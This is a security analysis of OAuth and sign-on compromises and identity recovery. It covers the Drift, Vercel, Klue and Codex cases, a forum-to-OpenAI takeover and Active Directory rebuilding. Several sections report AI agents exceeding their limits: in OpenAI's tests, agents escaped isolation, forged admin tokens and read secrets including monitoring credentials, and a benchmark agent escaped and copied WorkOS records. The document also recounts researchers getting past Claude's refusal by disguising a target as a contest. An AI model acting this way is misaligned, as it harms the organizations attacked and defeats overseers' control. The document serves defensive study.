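Companies also deliberately give outside software access to their data through OAuth grants. A sales team creates one when it connects its customer database to a chatbot, as does an engineer who connects a code repository to a review tool. Microsoft (2026) describes a series of campaigns between mid-2025 and mid-2026 in which attackers abused such grants to copy data from business applications such as Salesforce, a widely used customer database. The attackers phoned employees or broke into software suppliers, methods commonly associated with ShinyHunters. In the cases below, the attackers stole tokens that customers had issued to legitimate products, whereas Midnight Blizzard had created its own malicious applications to read Microsoft's mail.

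### What happens when Larkfield connects a tool

Larkfield connected its code-review tool in five steps.

1. An administrator clicked "connect" on the tool's website, which sent his browser to the repository's authorization server with a list of the permissions the tool wanted, called scopes.
2. The administrator signed in with his security key and approved the list.
3. The authorization server sent his browser back to the tool's website with a single-use code.
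4. The tool's own server exchanged this code, together with a secret that identifies the tool, for a refresh token and an access token that lasts one hour.
5. The tool's server stored the refresh token.

The supplier's database now contains a record like this:

```
customer        Larkfield
approved by     administrator 1107
service         code repository
scopes          read all repositories, write comments
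refresh token   (encrypted)
last used       2026-10-07 03:00 UTC
```

The same database has a record for every other customer, so one intrusion at the supplier can expose hundreds of companies. Encryption protects the tokens if a thief copies only the database. But the supplier's software has to decrypt a token to use it, so an intruder who controls that software can read the tokens.

The administrator's password and security key mattered only in the second step. The refresh token does not depend on either, so it may keep working after the administrator changes the password or adds a second factor. Some platforms cancel certain grants when a user changes a password, but cancelling all of them would break every connected tool each time. Ending the tool's subscription may not help either, because the token can stay valid in the supplier's database. To be certain of ending the tool's access,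 Larkfield has to revoke the grant at the repository, which issued it. Even then, an access token already in use may work for the rest of its hour.

### Salesloft Drift, March to August 2025

Salesloft, which makes software for sales teams, bought the AI chatbot company Drift in 2024. Customers use the chatbot to track their dealings with buyers and typically connect it to Salesforce. From March to June 2025, intruders had access to a Salesloft account on GitHub, a code-hosting service. The Record reports that they downloaded code, added a guest user, set up automated workflows and explored the systems behind both products. They then entered Drift's account in Amazon's cloud (AWS) and stole the tokens that connected Drift to its customers' other applications. Salesloft published these findings in September but, as CyberScoop pointed out, did not explain how the intruders got into the GitHub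 account.

The main account of what the group did with the tokens is *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), by Google's threat researchers, who call the group UNC6395. The paper dates the Salesforce exports from 8 August to at least 18 August. The group counted the records in a customer's database, including accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases, then exported them in bulk. It deleted the export jobs afterwards, but the logs survived.

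After each export, the group searched the records for AWS access keys, passwords and tokens for Snowflake, a company that stores data for other businesses. Larsen and colleagues think collecting such credentials was the main purpose of the campaign. Support cases can contain them because a customer may paste an access key into a ticket so that an engineer can reproduce a fault. A thief who finds the key can enter the customer's cloud account, even if the customer never used Drift.

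On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens, and Salesforce removed Drift from its application store. Salesloft said at first that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were unaffected, but on 28 August Google confirmed that the group had also stolen tokens for Drift Email. On 9 August, the group had used them to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. It could reach only mailboxes connected to Drift. Google then revoked the Drift Email tokens, which suggests that the 20 August revocation had not covered them. Each platform issues its own tokens, so revoking a supplier's tokens at Salesforce does not revoke its tokens at Google.

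SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability in OpenAI Codex Allowed GitHub Token Compromise* reports that more than 700 organizations were compromised. The Hacker News (2025) counted 22 that had confirmed an impact by September, so the larger figure is better read as a count of those potentially affected.

Security Affairs' *Hackers breached Salesloft's GitHub in March* lists one frontier AI developer, Google, as a victim, alongside Cloudflare, Zscaler and Palo Alto Networks. But Google, which is in a better position to know, said in its own advisory that it had not been a Drift customer and was not affected. The other labs' absence from the public lists doesn't show that they were unaffected, because the lists cover only a small share of the organizations that may have lost data.

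### Context.ai and one account at Vercel

An employee of Vercel, which hosts websites and web applications for developers, had connected a work Google account to an AI tool from a small company called Context.ai. According to Trend Micro, malware that steals saved credentials infected a computer at Context.ai around February 2026. In March, Context.ai found and blocked an intruder in its AWS account, but it learned only later that the intruder had probably also taken some users' OAuth tokens. The intruder appears to have used one of these tokens to access Vercel's Google Workspace, even though Vercel was not a Context.ai customer, as The Hacker News (2026) reports from the company's statement.

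According to Vercel (2026), the attacker then took over the employee's Google Workspace account, used it to enter the employee's Vercel account, and moved from there into internal systems. There, the attacker listed and decrypted customers' environment variables, which are settings that a program reads when it starts and often include API keys and database passwords. Customers could mark a variable as sensitive to prevent anyone from reading it back, but variables without that mark could be decrypted.

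Vercel disclosed the intrusion on 19 April and at first identified a limited group of affected customers. It later found a few more, along with some compromised accounts that it considers unrelated to the intrusion. It told customers to replace any exposed keys before deleting a project, because deleting the project doesn't disable the keys at the services that issued them. Someone using the ShinyHunters name offered the stolen data for $2 million. Vercel closed the incident on 16 October.

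The Context.ai grant covered one Vercel employee. The harm to Vercel's customers came from what that employee's account could open and from secrets that customers had left readable. An administrator reviewing the grant would have seen access to the employee's documents and email, and would have needed to know Vercel's internal systems well to recognize the danger.

### Klue's forgotten credential

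Klue sells software that collects information about competitors for its customers' sales staff. On 11 June 2026, attackers used an old credential to add code to the service that connects Klue with its customers' applications. The code collected the customers' OAuth tokens. FINRA, the US brokerage regulator, lists connections to Salesforce, HubSpot, SharePoint, Zoom, Slack and Google Drive among those affected (*Cybersecurity Alert*).

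Published accounts of the old credential differ. Huntress, a security company that lost data in the attack, described an API credential that Klue had created for a prototype and never removed, according to Help Net Security's *Klue breach lead to Salesforce data theft, Huntress affected* (2026). BetaKit's *Klue hack leads to customer data breach* adds that the credential reportedly dated from a limited pilot in 2022. Klue's *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary* (2026) instead describes a GitHub personal access token, a string that lets a program act as a GitHub user, and does not mention a pilot. These could all be the same credential. CrowdStrike, which Klue hired to investigate, could not establish how the attackers got the credential.

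Datadog's *Detecting the Klue supply chain attack in Salesforce instances* (2026) dates the first activity to 12:56 UTC on 11 June. ReliaQuest, another security company, saw scripts query customers' Salesforce databases for almost 24 hours. Klue says that Salesforce alerted it on 12 June and that it shut down the affected parts of its integration service the same morning.

Klue sent its customers a general warning on 13 June but did not say which of them had lost data. Some Huntress employees learned more on 16 June from an email that gave them 48 hours to contact the attackers, a group calling itself Icarus. About two dozen customers eventually confirmed that the attackers had accessed their Salesforce data (SecurityWeek's *More Klue Breach Victims Identified as Hackers Get Hacked*). These customers included the password manager LastPass and the security companies Huntress and Recorded Future.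 Huntress lost business contacts, price quotes and sales messages, but no passwords or customers' security data.

Afterwards, Klue banned GitHub personal access tokens throughout the company and moved its automated tasks to short-lived credentials. It also set up automated scanning for secrets and a central system for searching its logs. The ban is a sensible response to a forgotten token, but Klue introduced it only after the mistake had harmed customers.

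### GitHub tokens in OpenAI's Codex

Codex is OpenAI's coding agent. When a developer gives it a task, it starts a container (an isolated environment for running a program), copies the code repository into it, and signs in to GitHub with a short-lived OAuth token. In late December 2025, researchers at BeyondTrust, which had detected the theft of its own Okta session in 2023, told OpenAI that an attacker could steal this token.

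The flaw was that Codex did not check the name of a branch, a separate line of work within a repository, before inserting the name into a command. An attacker could therefore create a branch whose name contained commands. When a developer asked Codex to work on that branch, the container ran those commands and could send the token to the attacker. The researchers used invisible characters to hide the commands from the developer. According to SecurityWeek, they also automated the theft so that they could use the token before it expired and target several people working on the same repository.

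OpenAI fixed the flaw, and BeyondTrust published its report on 30 March 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI Codex vulnerability enabled GitHub token theft via command injection, report finds* (2026). Researchers discovered the flaw, so the case is little evidence of how often attackers steal tokens from coding agents. But it shows that a short token lifetime alone is a weak defence against theft by a program that needs only seconds.

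### How the cases compare

| Case | How the attacker got in | What the tokens opened | Time to detection | Who detected it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salesloft Drift | Salesloft's GitHub account, then Drift's AWS account | Customers' Salesforce records; mailboxes connected to Drift Email | About five months from the GitHub intrusion, and up to 12 days from the first exports | Unclear; Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens |
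| Context.ai and Vercel | Malware at Context.ai, then a user's token | One Vercel employee's Google Workspace account | Not disclosed | Not disclosed for Vercel; Context.ai noticed the intruder in its AWS account |
| Klue | An old credential for Klue's integration service | Customers' sales and support records | About a day | Salesforce, according to Klue |
| Codex | A malicious branch name | Repositories the developer had opened to Codex | No attack reported | BeyondTrust's researchers |

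Klue's customers got help much sooner than Drift's, but the attackers had already copied the data they wanted, because a day is enough time to copy a sales database. Faster detection did give the attackers less time to use any credentials they found in that data.

### Which controls would have stopped each theft

An administrator can set the company's accounts so that employees can't connect an outside application until a reviewer approves it. At Vercel, this setting would have blocked the Context.ai grant unless the reviewer had approved it. It would not have protected the customers of Drift and Klue, who wanted those products connected. A reviewer who examined Drift in 2024 could hardly have foreseen an intrusion into its owner's GitHub account the following year.

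Narrower scopes limit what a thief gets from an approved application. A company could let a chatbot read its sales contacts but not its support cases, where customers are more likely to have pasted keys, and a developer could connect Codex to one repository instead of all of them. Limited permissions seem to have helped in the Klue attack, where Datadog found that some of the attackers' queries failed because the integration's account lacked permission to read the table. However, suppliers often request broad access and offer no narrower choice, so the customer has to either restrict the integration's account or refuse the product.

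Network limits would probably have been the most effective defense against the Drift campaign. A customer can set Salesforce to accept an integration's requests only from the supplier's own addresses. The addresses that Google published for UNC6395 belong to the Tor anonymity network and to cloud servers at DigitalOcean and Amazon. A list of Drift's fixed addresses would have excluded them all, but a looser rule that admitted all of Amazon's cloud would have let the Amazon servers through. The same limit would have hindered the attackers who breached Klue, because they also used outside addresses. But they had code running inside Klue's integration service, so they could have tried sending their queries from there, where Klue had a better chance of noticing.

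An inventory of OAuth grants lets a company respond to a theft within minutes, although it does not block attackers. Vercel published the Context.ai application's identifier so that other Google Workspace administrators could search for it, and Larsen and colleagues told Drift customers to check every service they had connected. Larkfield's inventory should list each grant's owner, scopes and date of last use, and the kinds of secrets that the data it exposes might contain. Suppliers need an inventory too, because no customer could have found the credential that Klue had forgotten.

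Automatic expiry would have removed that credential long before June 2026, if it did date from a 2022 pilot. It helps less with tokens in daily use, because a thief can copy them while they are still valid. An authorization server can make copying riskier by issuing a new refresh token at every use and cancelling the old one. If a thief and the supplier hold the same token, the second to use it will present a cancelled token, and the server can then revoke the whole grant. An intruder who controls the supplier's live service can avoid this by saving each new token where the supplier's software reads it.

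Bulk queries are easy to recognize but hard to stop in time. Salesforce returns at most 2,000 records per request, according to Datadog, so a large export takes many requests. Suppose Larkfield has 400,000 support cases, and a connected sales tool normally makes 10 requests a night to collect new ones. A thief would need 200 requests to copy them all. An alert set at 30 requests would go off after he had copied 60,000 records, and at one request per second he would finish less than three minutes later. Larkfield would therefore need a rule that cuts off the tool automatically. Klue's attackers were slower and made mistakes. They queried many kinds of record and caused a burst of errors by asking for more than Salesforce would return, so an attentive customer could have caught them partway through.

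Customers could also have made the stolen records less useful. If Larkfield's support system removes access keys from incoming tickets and tells senders to replace the keys, a thief who copies the tickets gets names and complaints but no way into another company's cloud account. An AI lab has particular reason to do this because its customers hold API keys and are likely to paste them into support tickets.

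### Strict approval and unapproved tools

A reasonable objection to strict approval is that employees who have to wait weeks for permission may use a tool without asking. This matters more at an AI lab, where staff are probably quicker than most to try new AI products. These products often need broad access to be useful, because an assistant that answers questions about a person's work has to read that person's mail and documents.

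The Vercel case does not settle the argument. The employee was using a product that the company had not bought, as we would expect if the objection were right. But Vercel did not say in its bulletin whether it required approval at the time, so there is no reason to think that strict rules drove the employee to Context.ai. The employee could have done the same if there were no rules.

The objection also treats using a tool and connecting it as the same thing. If Larkfield blocks unapproved grants, Ines can still sign up for an AI assistant with a personal address and paste in a document. Larkfield may never find out, and a thief who breaks into the supplier will get that document. A grant would have given the thief her mailbox and files, including everything that arrived after she connected the tool. The block therefore prevents the larger loss even if some staff work around it, but it doesn't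 protect the pasted document.

Larkfield can reduce the temptation by approving low-risk applications quickly. It could automatically allow applications that request only a name and email address for signing in, and promise an answer within two working days on applications that read a limited set of ordinary business data. Requests to read mail, shared files or code would need a proper review. If forty people ask for the same kind of assistant, Larkfield should choose one, negotiate narrow scopes with the supplier and offer it to everyone.

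The approval has to cover the application's scopes as well as its name. Otherwise, a tool that Larkfield allowed for signing in could later request access to Ines's mailbox, and she could grant it without review.

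## Tests and breaches of sign-in systems at AI labs and their suppliers, 2026

OpenAI has a public help forum for users of ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex. Discourse supplies and hosts the forum. Visitors can sign in with their OpenAI accounts, so the forum is a relying party of OpenAI's identity provider. On 25 July 2026, three researchers from a small security company broke into the forum and used it to take over ChatGPT and Codex accounts belonging to OpenAI employees. One of those accounts gave them a way into OpenAI's private code.

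### From a help forum to an internal repository

Hacktron (2026), the researchers' company, published its account of the attack in September. The team had studied OpenAI's services and suspected that the shared sign-in would let an intruder move from the forum to more valuable accounts. They gained control of the forum's server by uploading an image that made an outdated image-decoding library run their code. They then used a flaw in "Sign in with OpenAI" to take over the accounts of people active on the forum, without those people having to click on anything.

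One employee had connected Codex to OpenAI's organization on GitHub. The researchers told that employee's Codex to open a harmless pull request (a proposed change for others to review) in OpenAI's main internal repository. They chose this proof because it didn't require reading any code. OpenAI asked Hacktron to remove the link to the pull request from the published report, which suggests that OpenAI doesn't dispute that the pull request exists.

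| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 July | The team starts examining how the forum handles images |
| 25 July, 05:00–06:00 | It runs code on the forum's server and gains administrator access |
| 08:00–10:00 | It confirms that the forum leads to other OpenAI products and reports this to OpenAI |
| 13:30–15:30 | It enters an employee's account, opens the pull request and stops testing |
| 22:49 | OpenAI confirms that it has fixed its side, roughly 14 hours after the report |
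| 27 July | Discourse has a fix ready for the forum software |

OpenAI was able to close the route to its accounts two days before Discourse had repaired the forum because the more serious flaw was in OpenAI's own sign-in. But the researchers entered the employee's account several hours after reporting the flaw, so an attacker who had found it independently could also have got in during those hours.

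OpenAI paid a $6,500 reward. Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools* describes the team as working under OpenAI's bug bounty program, which pays outsiders who report security flaws. OpenAI disputes this in a comment that Hacktron printed, saying that the program explicitly excluded tests against the forum and that the reward was only for the flaw on OpenAI's side.

The exclusion is reasonable, since a company can't normally invite strangers to attack another company's servers, but it left a weakly protected relying party untested. Larkfield could avoid this by setting up a dummy forum on its own machines, giving testers full control of it and every token it receives, and paying for any route they find to another service. Such a test could have revealed OpenAI's sign-on flaw without anyone touching Discourse's servers.

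### What the sign-on flaw may have been

Hacktron describes this flaw only as a misconfiguration and says that an intruder in any other service that used OpenAI's sign-in would have gained the same access. Tom's Hardware adds that the team took session tokens from the forum's database and that the forum did not properly separate its users' sessions from those of other OpenAI services. Hacktron's report contains neither detail, and the article gives no source for either.

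According to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*, an OpenAI spokesperson said that the company had "narrowed the permissions on Community sign-in tokens" and revoked the affected tokens and sessions. OpenAI's community forum had therefore probably been receiving tokens that could do more than sign someone in to it. In April, Lilly (2026) confirmed in *OIDC Error for OpenAI Discourse forum* that the forum's sign-in was working again after a fault. Discourse had labelled that support thread "openid-connect", so the forum seems to have used the standard sign-in exchange.

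Suppose Larkfield offers a public chatbot and a help forum, and Ines signs in to the forum to answer a question. The forum's server might receive either of these invented tokens:

```
all that the forum needs    { "sub": "24817",
                              "aud": "help-forum",
                              "scope": "read name and email" }

one that would explain      { "sub": "24817",
such a takeover               "aud": "all Larkfield services",
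                              "scope": "act as this user" }
```

An intruder who copies both tokens from the forum's server can use the first to learn Ines's name and email address, and the second to open her chatbot account and everything she has connected to it. Her security key can't stop him after sign-in, and the audience check wouldn't help either, because the provider made the second token valid for every service. OpenAI has not confirmed that it made this mistake.

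Larkfield can register the forum to receive only names and email addresses, and have every other service reject the forum's tokens. It can also give staff who answer questions there separate accounts with no connected tools. Such accounts would have limited the damage at OpenAI even with the sign-on flaw, though staff would have to remember which account to use.

### How close the researchers came to model weights

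Hacktron showed that an intruder could get from an externally hosted forum into employees' accounts, and from one of those accounts into a private code repository. It says it compromised several employees' accounts but describes only one in detail. An intruder might also have reached email and Slack if employees had connected them, but the researchers say they stopped testing after the pull request. As at Vercel, the possible harm depended on what one person's account could access.

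Nobody has shown that the researchers could have reached model weights. They didn't try, and neither they nor OpenAI has described a way to do it. CBS News raises weight theft as a danger and reasons that if a small company could break into OpenAI, an enemy state probably could too. A state could likely have broken into the accounts, but the test didn't show how much further it would have had to go to reach the weights.

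Access to the code could still help an attacker reach the weights. At Larkfield, the repository shows which programs read the weight store and may contain forgotten keys. A pull request can also be dangerous before anyone reviews it, because many companies automatically run tests on proposed changes. If Larkfield's test machines could read the weight store, an attacker could propose a change that copied the weights during the tests. Larkfield should run unreviewed code only on machines outside the weight environment.

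### Tokens and keys in OpenAI's research environment

Besides employee sign-in, labs have identity systems near their weights that serve machines. Research machines use credentials to fetch software and data, and some of the services they use issue their own tokens. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident describes how AI agents repeatedly took over one such service.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. The agents under test escaped their isolated machines and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They also attacked OpenAI's own copy of Artifactory, a server that supplied software packages to the test machines. Artifactory signs and checks its own tokens, so it acts as a small identity provider for programs.

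OpenAI had given many test machines the same Artifactory credential. On 26 June, agents used it to get a genuine refresh token, then submitted that token with an administrator token they had forged. The forged token's signature was invalid, but Artifactory's refresh service accepted it and returned a new administrator token with a valid signature. Within 22 minutes, the agents had created two administrator accounts, which would have kept working after the new token expired.

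A monitoring tool flagged related activity the next day, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. Responders found the takeover on 5 July, after the agents' heavy use made Artifactory unavailable. They rebuilt the server, removed the shared credential from new jobs and blocked the flawed refresh route.

On 13 July, agents used a different flaw to run code inside the rebuilt server, copied its signing key and forged another administrator token. Six days later, in a separate test, agents running on a different model found the encrypted key, the means to decrypt it and a program for forging tokens. Earlier agents had left these in a part of Artifactory that anyone on the network could read without signing in. The later agents forged a new administrator token, which Artifactory accepted.

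| Date | What the agents started with | What they obtained | What might have stopped them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 June | A credential shared by many jobs | A genuine administrator token | Checking the signature before refreshing a token |
| 13 July | Code running inside Artifactory | The signing key | Keeping the key in a hardware module |
| 19 July | The key left behind by other agents | A new forged administrator token | Replacing the key after the theft |
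| 19 July | Tokens taken from a compromised machine | 956 stored secrets | Letting each token read only the secrets its job needs |

A hardware module would have prevented the agents on 13 July from leaving a usable key for others to find. OpenAI did not replace the key between 13 and 19 July because it did not yet know about the theft. Automatic daily replacement would have made the copied key useless by 19 July, unless the agents had also stolen the next one.

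The 956 secrets were in OpenAI's cloud secret manager. They included Artifactory's master keys, as well as credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's monitoring tool. That tool had raised an alert about unusual identity-related requests 2 hours and 40 minutes before the agents read the secrets. Responders began stopping the tests almost three hours after that.

OpenAI reports no theft of its weights. It later moved the saved weights of the model family behind most of the activity into restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original research locations, and began rekeying them. These measures appear to have been meant to contain the models, and are not evidence that anyone had copied the weights. But OpenAI names only some of the 956 secrets, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them could have given access to weight storage.

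These failures did not start with an employee's password or an Okta or Microsoft account. Even if a lab's corporate sign-on accounts gave no access to its model weights, a package server on the research network could still expose them.

### The WorkOS records

WorkOS sells components that software companies can add to their web applications so that business customers can sign in through their own identity providers.

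On 25 October 2026, an AI agent got into an internal tool that WorkOS's sales and customer-facing staff used to look up accounts. According to WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), the agent had escaped from its isolated test environment while a security researcher was using it in a hacking benchmark. The tool's API was open to the internet by mistake and accepted a predictable credential meant only for software development. On 30 October, the agent copied records in bulk, which it could do quickly because the API had no rate limit. WorkOS discovered the intrusion that day, after the copying had finished, when an employee noticed unusually heavy use of a connected system.

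WorkOS had moved most of its internal tools to a platform with stronger protections, but the intrusion began with one it had not moved. Cloudflare's 2023 intrusion also began with a small part of its security work that was unfinished.

At first, WorkOS did not know who was responsible. *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026), a report on hackers' use of AI tools, included the incident. The researcher came forward between 3 and 5 November with technical evidence, which WorkOS and an outside forensics firm matched to the company's logs. The researcher also said that the data had been deleted and not shared, but WorkOS has mainly the researcher's word for the deletion.

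WorkOS's first notice, *October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), reported no evidence that anyone had entered the production services customers use. The forensics firm later confirmed that the incident affected only sales and support data. WorkOS does not name the affected customers in either notice, so outsiders can't tell from them whether any AI lab lost records.

Suppose Larkfield sells access to its models and uses a supplier like WorkOS to sign in its customers' staff. An intruder who controlled the supplier's sign-on service could sign in to Larkfield's website as any of those people. If he had only the supplier's sales records, which contain no signing key or session, he would still have to deceive someone or find another flaw.

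The records would make deception easier, though, because they included names, phone numbers, job titles, extracts from support conversations, and the status of customers' sign-on connections. A caller who knows that Larkfield's directory connection failed on Tuesday, and which engineer reported it, can phone that engineer about the fault and ask her to sign in on a fake repair page. WorkOS warned customers to verify unexpected requests even if they mentioned a real colleague or conversation. The list of support contacts stolen from Okta in 2023 posed a similar danger but contained much less detail.

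Larkfield could prepare by telling staff that suppliers' engineers never ask them to sign in during a call, and by calling suppliers back on a number it already has. Security keys would not prevent a caller from trying to persuade an administrator to change the connection's settings.

### What the attacks cost in time and money

Only the forum attack comes with figures for cost, and they are easy to misread.

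| Reported figure | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 72 hours | From the first finding to OpenAI's repository | The team's earlier study of OpenAI's services |
| Less than $3,000 in AI model fees | A two-month campaign that also covered Slack, Meta and others | The pay of three researchers |
| About three hours | A newer model's first working exploit, on a local Mac | Adapting it to the forum's server, and the older model's earlier work |
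| Two to three months without AI | One researcher's estimate for doing the same attack alone | Any measurement |

If the three researchers worked full-time for two months at $10,000 a month each, their pay would be $60,000, or twenty times the model fees. Agents may still save a lot of labor on each target. Hacktron says that the OpenAI attack took an agent a few days and people a few hours, and that adapting the image exploit to another company usually took one or two days.

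The team found the image flaw with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, but that model could not make the exploit work reliably against the forum's normal protections. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on the evening of 24 July, and the team started again with it. CNA's *Researchers used Claude to breach OpenAI's internal systems* reports that the newer model produced a working hack in about three hours. The team had already identified the flaw and learned from its failed attempts, so this was not a controlled comparison of the two models.

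Mohan Pedhapati, one of the researchers, told CBS News that he could now carry out such an attack in less than a day. His experience makes the estimate worth taking seriously, but his company offers security help, so it has an interest in making the threat look urgent.

It is also unclear how much the model's safeguards slowed the team. Tom's Hardware reports that the researchers used a version of Claude with relaxed restrictions for authorized security work. But Hacktron says the model refused to write exploits for remote systems, so the team disguised its own test server as part of a hacking contest. If that is right, the refusal only briefly delayed the team, and a criminal might have got around it too.

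Most of these figures concern the break-in to the forum rather than the sign-on flaw. In *Claude Didn't Hack OpenAI. OpenAI's OpSec Did*, Trent (2026) argues that the model helped write the image exploit, while people chose the target and exploited the weakness in OpenAI's sign-in. The timeline gives only a rough measure of the identity step. The team confirmed and reported the takeover two to five hours after gaining control of the forum, but they had suspected that route before they began.

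The other two incidents add little evidence on cost. WorkOS's agent got in with a predictable credential, and an attacker would not have needed an advanced model to do that. OpenAI gave some of its agents far more computing effort than its public products allow, and it has not published the cost. Its incident is good evidence of what agents can do with tokens and keys, but it is not good evidence that an ordinary criminal could afford to do the same.

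Even so, the July attack is a good reason not to rely on an annual security test. The forum's software did not change on the night of 24 July, but a flaw that the researchers had been unable to exploit became usable within hours. Larkfield should repeat its dummy-forum test whenever it connects a new relying party, and soon after a much stronger model becomes available.

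## Rebuilding an identity system after total compromise

OpenAI rebuilt its package server after AI agents took it over in the summer of 2026, and agents then took over the rebuilt server too. A company's main identity provider is harder to repair after a takeover, because responders normally use it to sign in to their laptops, messaging and backups, and they can no longer trust any of those either.

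### Maersk without its domain controllers

On 27 June 2017, malware called NotPetya spread from a Ukrainian tax program to companies around the world. Its makers, probably Russian military intelligence, had designed it to destroy data, although it demanded a ransom. At the Danish shipping company Maersk, a domain administrator had logged on the day before to a server that ran the tax program, so the malware could steal the administrator's credentials and use them across the network. It infected 55,000 PCs and 7,000 servers within seven minutes, according to Adam Banks, Maersk's technology chief, in Computer Weekly's *NotPetya offers industry-wide lessons, says Maersk's tech chief* (2019). Banks guessed that only 400 to 500 machines would have been affected if nobody had held permanent administrator rights.

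Maersk had about 150 domain controllers and relied on each of them to restore the others. *NotPetya* (Steinberg, Stepan and Neary, 2021) explains that nobody had planned for losing them all at once. Staff found backups of most individual servers, but without a directory they had no easy way to recover the company's data. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025* (2025), Banks also said that the index of the backups was on an infected server, the internet phones were dead, and the gates at the Copenhagen office had stopped working. He had his assistant write phone numbers on a sheet of paper.

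One of Maersk's domain controllers survived because a power cut had taken its office offline. Steinberg and colleagues place that office in Ghana, while Banks and Andy Powell, later Maersk's security chief, place it in Lagos. Banks thought the surviving copy saved up to four weeks. Maersk still took nine days to restore Active Directory, which Powell called "not good enough" in The Daily Swig's *Serendipity intervened to rescue world's largest shipping conglomerate in 2017*. He set a target of 24 hours. A company could hardly meet that target without an offline backup and a team that has practised restoring it.

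### Government networks that still worked

After the SolarWinds intrusion, the affected US agencies still had working directories but could no longer trust them. CISA's *Eviction Guidance for Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* (2021) covers agencies that had found the intruders active beyond the malicious Orion code. If the intruders had administrator credentials or had forged SAML assertions, CISA wanted the agency to assume that everything accepting the same identities was compromised. Repairing individual accounts would probably not remove the intruders.

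CISA told agencies to keep their plans off the compromised systems and to disconnect their networks from the internet for three to five days. An agency could leave unaffected machines connected if it could reliably identify every compromised machine and account, which is hard because an intruder with stolen credentials usually looks like an ordinary user.

Maersk's responders could rely on their surviving controller because it had been off when the malware spread. An agency that restored last week's backup might also restore the intruders' accounts, because the intruders could have been inside its network for months.

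### The order of work

CISA's *Eviction Strategies Tool Released* (2025) describes a free planning tool that the agency released in July 2025. The tool matches an intruder's methods with countermeasures. Jermaine Roebuck of CISA told MeriTalk that organizations had struggled with the "correct sequencing of actions" when trying to remove advanced attackers.

The recovery order below draws on CISA's 2021 guidance, Microsoft's *Advice for incident responders on recovery from systemic identity compromises* (2020), and *Octo Tempest* (rpeckham, 2024), a Microsoft playbook for recovering from attacks by a criminal group that uses deception to get into companies.

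| Step | What the intruder can do if Larkfield leaves it out |
|---|---|
| 1. Communicate outside the company's systems | Read the plan and prepare another way in |
| 2. Work from clean devices | Record the new administrators' credentials |
| 3. Appoint a few new administrators | Use an old administrator account to undo the repairs |
| 4. Isolate the network | Watch the changes and respond to them |
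| 5. Restore or rebuild the directory | Copy every new key and password from a controller he still runs |
| 6. Reset krbtgt twice | Forge Kerberos tickets with the old key |
| 7. Replace federation certificates and remove added identity providers | Forge SAML assertions or sign in through a provider of his own |
| 8. Revoke sessions and refresh tokens | Continue in a session he opened before the repair |
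| 9. Review OAuth grants and applications | Read mail through an application, with no user signed in |
| 10. Re-enroll authenticators in person | Sign in with a security key he registered in somebody else's name |
| 11. Rotate machine secrets | Sign in as a program |

The first five steps give Larkfield's staff a place to work where the intruder can't watch them. The later steps create new secrets or revoke old ones, and a new secret is useful only if the intruder can't read it. Microsoft therefore advises companies to replace the federation certificate only after regaining control of the directory and blocking the intruder's access to the certificate. CISA likewise has agencies revoke cloud tokens after securing the administrators' accounts, because an intruder who still controls one of those accounts can sign in again.

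The sources disagree about when to reset krbtgt, the account whose key protects Kerberos tickets. CISA places the reset immediately after disconnecting the network, before removing malware. Shaikh and Garg, two Microsoft engineers, write that recovery teams typically reset it after closing all the back doors. Disconnecting the network stops an intruder from sending commands, but malware on a domain controller could save the new key and send it out once the network reconnects. Larkfield should therefore reset krbtgt in a cleaned, isolated copy of the directory, or repeat the resets before reconnecting.

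Microsoft also advises investigating quietly before starting repairs, since an intruder who notices them may hide or add more ways in. But if the intruder might be able to copy the lab's weights, the lab should shut off access to the weight store immediately and accept that the intruder may notice.

### Why krbtgt needs two resets

Domain controllers accept tickets made with either of the two most recent krbtgt keys. Here, K0 is the stolen key, and K1 and K2 are its replacements.

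| Time | Keys accepted | A ticket forged with K0 | A ticket forged with K1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the resets | K0 and its predecessor | Works | K1 does not exist yet |
| After the first reset | K0 and K1 | Works | Works |
| After the second reset | K1 and K2 | Fails | Works |

Microsoft's *Active Directory Forest Recovery* requires ten hours between the two KRBTGT password resets because tickets last ten hours by default. A company that allows longer tickets has to wait longer. The wait gives every domain controller time to receive the key from the first reset and ordinary users time to exchange their old tickets. CISA's *Reset Kerberos Ticket Granting Ticket (KRBTGT) Password Twice* (2025) warns that some computers that don't run Windows may be unable to get new tickets until the old ones expire.

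On a live network, the interval also gives a forger ten more hours with K0. FRSecure's *KRBTGT Password Reset Guide* advises never making both resets at once. Doing so can leave domain controllers out of sync and force staff to restart servers, which may destroy evidence. Isolating the network removes most of the dilemma, because an outsider can no longer reach it to present a forged ticket.

The last column of the table shows why two resets may not be enough. If the intruder still controls a domain controller after the first reset, he can copy K1, and the controllers will accept it even after the second. Larkfield would then need two more resets after removing him.

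AD FS has a similar overlap. After staff replace a certificate once, the old one still works so that relying parties have time to update. Staff therefore have to replace the certificate twice, update Entra ID and every other relying party, and confirm that none of them accepts the old one. Microsoft considers it safer to end federation and let the cloud provider check sign-ins itself. If the intruder has added federation to a domain, as Storm-0501 did, rpeckham recommends the same change for that domain, which stops the intruder from creating further tokens that Entra ID will accept.

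### Restoring the old directory or building a new one

An Active Directory forest is a group of domains that share a common structure and trust one another. To restore one, responders use good backups to restore at least one controller from each domain on an isolated network. Commvault's *Manual Runbook Steps for Active Directory Forest Recovery* warns that contact with an original controller could bring the corruption back. On each restored controller, responders delete the records of all the other controllers, reset the passwords of the controller itself, the krbtgt account and the built-in administrator, and remove trusts with outside domains. They then build new controllers from the restored ones, which they retire afterward.

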